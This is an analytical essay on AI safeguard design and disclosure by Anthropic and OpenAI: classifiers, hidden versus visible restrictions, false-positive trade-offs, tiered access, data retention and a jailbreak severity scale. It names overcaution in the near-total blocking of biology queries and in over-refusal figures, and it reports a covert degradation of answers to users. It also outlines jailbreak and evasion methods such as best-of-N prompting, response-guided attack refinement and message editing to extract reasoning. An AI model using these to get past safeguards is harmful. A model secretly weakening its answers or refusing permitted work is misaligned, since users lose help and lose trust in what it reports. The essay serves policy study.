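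Anthropic's handling of system prompts is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle. It publishes Claude's system prompts and doesn't count a trick that reveals one as a cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, is much broader. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave in general, including whose instructions take priority and how to handle dangerous information. Anyone can compare a model's behaviour with it. But it consists mostly of principles and examples, so an attacker learns less from it about particular hacking tasks than from Anthropic's list.

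In late 2025, OpenAI went further and released two safety classifiers for anyone to download. A business gives the classifier a written policy, and the classifier judges whether messages comply with it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, asked outside experts whether the release would help attackers. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, expected it to make these and similar safeguards easier to bypass. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "some kind of short-term pain" but stronger defences in the long run.

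Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought determined jailbreakers would succeed anyway, and that open classifiers would still help businesses stop everyone else. His group had accidentally found a method that bypassed every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. That was in 2025, and the best-protected models have since become much harder to jailbreak, so keeping their classifiers secret may now matter more. Zhang and colleagues' experiments also support Krueger, since their attacks worked far better on a classifier whose parameters they could inspect.

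OpenAI's view of the risk is unclear. The company referred Nolan to its announcement and technical report. Mavroudis guessed that OpenAI considered the danger to its main models low because they have other safeguards.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The public version omits some company secrets, preliminary analyses and "information that could enable threat actors".

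Government testers see much more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave them the design of its safeguards, known weaknesses, specific prohibited requests and direct access to classifier scores. This let the testers concentrate on promising areas. Attackers would presumably benefit in the same way, which is a good reason not to publish these details.

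When a developer withholds information, most outsiders have to trust its claims. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made this complaint about an Anthropic model that the company had declined to release publicly. In comments posted in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. In Khlaaf's view, the restriction helped the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking its claims. Giving government testers access only partly solves this problem, because the public still depends on what the testers and the developer choose to report.

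### Visible or hidden safeguards

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic chose to hide its intervention in another area, the development of leading language models. It disclosed this only in the model's 319-page technical report, not in the launch announcement.

According to the original wording, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic's methods included altering the prompt, adding steering vectors and slightly adjusting the model's parameters. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, that would be roughly 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, so the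 real share may have been lower, but the effect on an AI lab could still have been large.

According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction also affects people who ignore the terms.

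*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the restriction. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could target fewer requests, so Anthropic could launch sooner and with very few false positives. Anthropic thus acknowledged that it chose the form of a safeguard because of how attackers would react to it.

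Developers have a sound technical argument for giving a slightly worse answer without telling the user, because a notice would give an attacker clearer feedback. The US think tank CNAS (2026) describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that refines attacks using only the target's responses.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that if hiding a safeguard makes it more robust, it's odd that Anthropic used visible ones against hacking and biological weapons. One possible reason is that hidden failures are dangerous for defenders. A security team given a deliberately incomplete list of flaws might conclude that its software was safe.

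Readers of the post disagreed about whether the restriction's targets would have noticed it. One thought a Chinese lab would recognise weakened answers within a few hours and then treat them like refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare its answers with. A large lab could at least compare them with answers from other leading models, and has more resources to do so than a university researcher. Hiding the restriction may therefore have been least effective against the organisations Anthropic was most worried about.

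The reaction was hostile, even among people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else.

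Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that one misplaced element can damn an otherwise comprehensive safety policy.

Hiding the restriction also prevented users from reporting its false positives, and such reports help the developer correct its classifiers. The restriction's scope could have grown without outsiders noticing. Some safety researchers hesitated to use Fable at all because their work resembles the development of new models and they couldn't tell whether the restriction applied to them.

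Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 visibly, as it did in the other areas. Software that uses Fable would also receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. One reader of the post had already had a request sent to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the reader wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. The reversal came too soon to show whether hiding the restriction would have worked against attackers, but hiding it had already made some users trust Anthropic less.

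### How many harmless requests to block

A wider safety margin stops more harmful requests at the cost of blocking more harmless ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| Safety margin | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 4,995 |
| Wide | 10 | 49,950 |

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks 44,955 more harmless ones, or about 1,124 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is worth using only if letting a harmful request through does more than about 1,124 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That may be true of help with a biological weapon, but probably not of help with a spam email.

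Falling back to a weaker model, instead of refusing, lowers the damage needed to justify intervening. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is only a fifth as annoying as a refusal, a harmful request has to do only about 225 times as much damage as a refusal would. Anthropic described a fallback as a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable. But abusers may get an answer too, so a fallback is suitable only if the weaker model can't give them much dangerous help.

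A developer can also reduce false positives by checking flagged exchanges a second time. In the newer version of its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic runs a lightweight classifier on every exchange and sends only the flagged ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. If the first flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second blocks 4% of those, the system blocks only 0.2% of harmless exchanges. But a harmful exchange now gets through if either classifier misses it. If the first catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 98% of those it checks, together they catch about 97%.

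Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic also wanted to release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier.

By August 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the rules behind the classifier, consulted outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology-related requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85%. Fable could now help interpret lab results or explain symptoms, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. The change therefore helped professional biologists much less than it helped patients and students.

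Anthropic may have lost business because of the strict settings. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

In September 2026, Anthropic also relaxed its cybersecurity rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of this drop came from letting users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, rather than from better accuracy. In July, Anthropic had wanted to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. The September announcement doesn't include that exception, although Fable 5.1 still doesn't develop exploits or scan compiled programs for flaws.

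Anthropic presented the change as a response to customers and as support for defensive work. It had already argued in July that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and discloses a flaw. It didn't explain why searches it considered too risky in July were acceptable in September. Rival models may have caught up, or Anthropic may have decided that blocking exploits was enough.

Anthropic tightened a different safeguard in the same release. People who copy models had been editing Claude's earlier messages in a conversation to extract its reasoning. New API accounts can no longer edit those messages while keeping the record of that reasoning. Anthropic said the change targets attackers, and acknowledged that it would eventually disrupt a small number of customers' software.

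### Partial answers

A developer can also train a model to give the safe part of an answer. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completion, with GPT-5 in 2025. The model adjusts its answer according to how much harm the answer could do, instead of only accepting or refusing the request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows two possible replies to a request for a working exploit of a published software flaw. In one, the user sees a notice that the system has flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk. In the other, the model declines to write the exploit but offers to help find affected versions, search logs for signs of an attack or explain how to fix the flaw. OpenAI has therefore added partial answers while keeping some flat blocks.

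A partial answer helps a defender more than a refusal does, since the defender may only need to know whether a system is vulnerable. Its effect on attackers is less certain. In OpenAI's example, the model states clearly what it won't do, so an attacker learns as much about the boundary as from an ordinary refusal. An attacker might also combine several harmless-looking parts. But people who ask for something dangerous out of curiosity may accept the safe answer and stop.

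OpenAI doesn't discuss these reactions in its post, where it explains the policy mainly as a way to help defenders. In its notice, it suggests that users who disagree with a block try rephrasing the request. This advice helps honest users, but rephrasing is also the obvious next step for an attacker.

### Whom to trust with fewer safeguards

The same request can be legitimate from one person and criminal from another, so a developer can apply looser rules to people it has checked. OpenAI set up three levels of access to its cybersecurity abilities:

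| Access level | Intended for | What happens in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General use | Won't write an exploit for a published flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Writes the exploit, but won't use it on a live server |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attack testing and similar work | Builds a tool to attack a live server and runs it on a test system |

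OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and didn't expect it to be much more capable. The company argued that AI's hacking skills are most useful for helping defenders find and fix weaknesses faster, and that the model at the middle level of access still refused some authorised work. It also wanted to learn from a small group of partners before expanding access. In return, users face stronger identity checks, limits on approved uses and more monitoring. By contrast, xAI gave the general public loose image rules in Grok, without comparable checks on who was using it.

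Vetting can keep out most malicious applicants and still leave a developer seriously exposed to account theft. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 20 of them are malicious, and the checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones. The developer admits 882 honest people and two malicious ones. If criminals later take over 1% of the approved accounts, they gain about nine more, so stolen accounts become a bigger problem than false applications.

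From June 2026, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive models to have a login that resists phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their credentials. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login systems offer this protection. OpenAI's post doesn't give the reason, but the rule would make little sense unless the company expected criminals to target approved users.

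Anthropic also restricts its least guarded models to people it has vetted. In July, it said it would block professional attack testing on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to "known good actors". By September, it had a verification programme for cybersecurity and another for life sciences, which it developed with the US government. The cybersecurity programme then covered only some less capable models, but Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class ones.

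Much of the burden of such checks falls on honest people who fail them or never apply. Large companies can usually prove who they are and wait for approval, while an independent researcher or a small firm in another country may find both harder. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic was working with the government to expand access.

### Keeping records of what users do

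Some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, 300 of them have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^300). A system that deletes each request immediately can't link it to the failed attempts that came before.

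For this reason, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and other Mythos-class models. It already kept data from consumer accounts, so the change affected organisations whose agreements had let them use Claude without retention. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

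Anthropic's public explanation is largely about attackers, but the policy also burdened honest customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Banks, law firms and healthcare companies often have strict rules about who may hold or see their data. They may also have to notify their own clients and change contracts before another company can store that data.

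*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic announced in September 2026 after discussions with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for patterns of misuse across sessions and accounts, but they send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

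This arrangement suits attacks in which a criminal steals a company's access keys, because the company wants to stop the thief and can quickly check which activity is its own. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the warning then goes to the people behind it. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces that risk. Anthropic also let these customers use Fable without data retention until the new system was ready, accepting a temporary gap in its monitoring to keep them as customers.

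### What to promise

A developer that promises perfect protection makes it easy for a publicity-seeker to prove it wrong. Anthropic made a narrower promise when it launched Fable 5. It expected some universal jailbreaks to remain possible, and aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale.

A promise like this depends heavily on how quickly the developer detects and blocks jailbreaks, because one that soon stops working may not be worth the effort of finding. A jailbreak would disprove Anthropic's claim if criminals used it for months without detection, but its existence alone would not.

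A modest promise should also make a jailbreak less valuable to people who want to embarrass the developer, but Anthropic gave only technical reasons for its caution. It did consider attackers when deciding how strong the safeguards had to be. It wrote at launch that Mythos-level abilities were valuable to many adversaries, so it expected them to try to get past the safeguards.

People can also easily overlook a carefully worded promise. Anthropic's warning about jailbreaks didn't prevent the suspension of Fable 5. The company concluded that the industry needed an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

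### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic's proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
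| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The method takes specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The method is already public |

An assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 (informational) and stops. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, up to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so if "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

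The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, even if the method rarely works. Another reason would be that the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

In the Log4Shell example, the same output would have rated as serious in December 2021 but rates zero today. This shows why capability gain comes first, and also that ratings go out of date. If open-weight models match a leading model's hacking skills after about half a year, a jailbreak rated high in June may deserve a much lower rating by December.

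Because a jailbreak's severity rating depends partly on how easily others can discover it, a hobbyist can raise the rating by publishing the jailbreak or keep it down by reporting privately. This difference reflects the real danger and gives developers another reason to make private reporting attractive.

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably have rated at or near zero on its scale, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic drafted the scale after that dispute, so it had an interest in a rule that supported its position. The rule is still reasonable, since output that anyone can already get does little extra harm. But the scale might not have settled the dispute in time, because officials acted before Anthropic had finished comparing the output with that of other models. To use the scale, a government would need to run its own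 tests or trust the developer's results.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks. For the most severe ones, such as those attackers are using to disrupt banks or power grids, it has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

The scale already seems to have affected what Anthropic says about its products. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1 in September, it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. The newer wording takes into account how dangerous a jailbreak is, not just how broadly it works, but it doesn't rule out jailbreaks below the top level, including those the scale rates as high.
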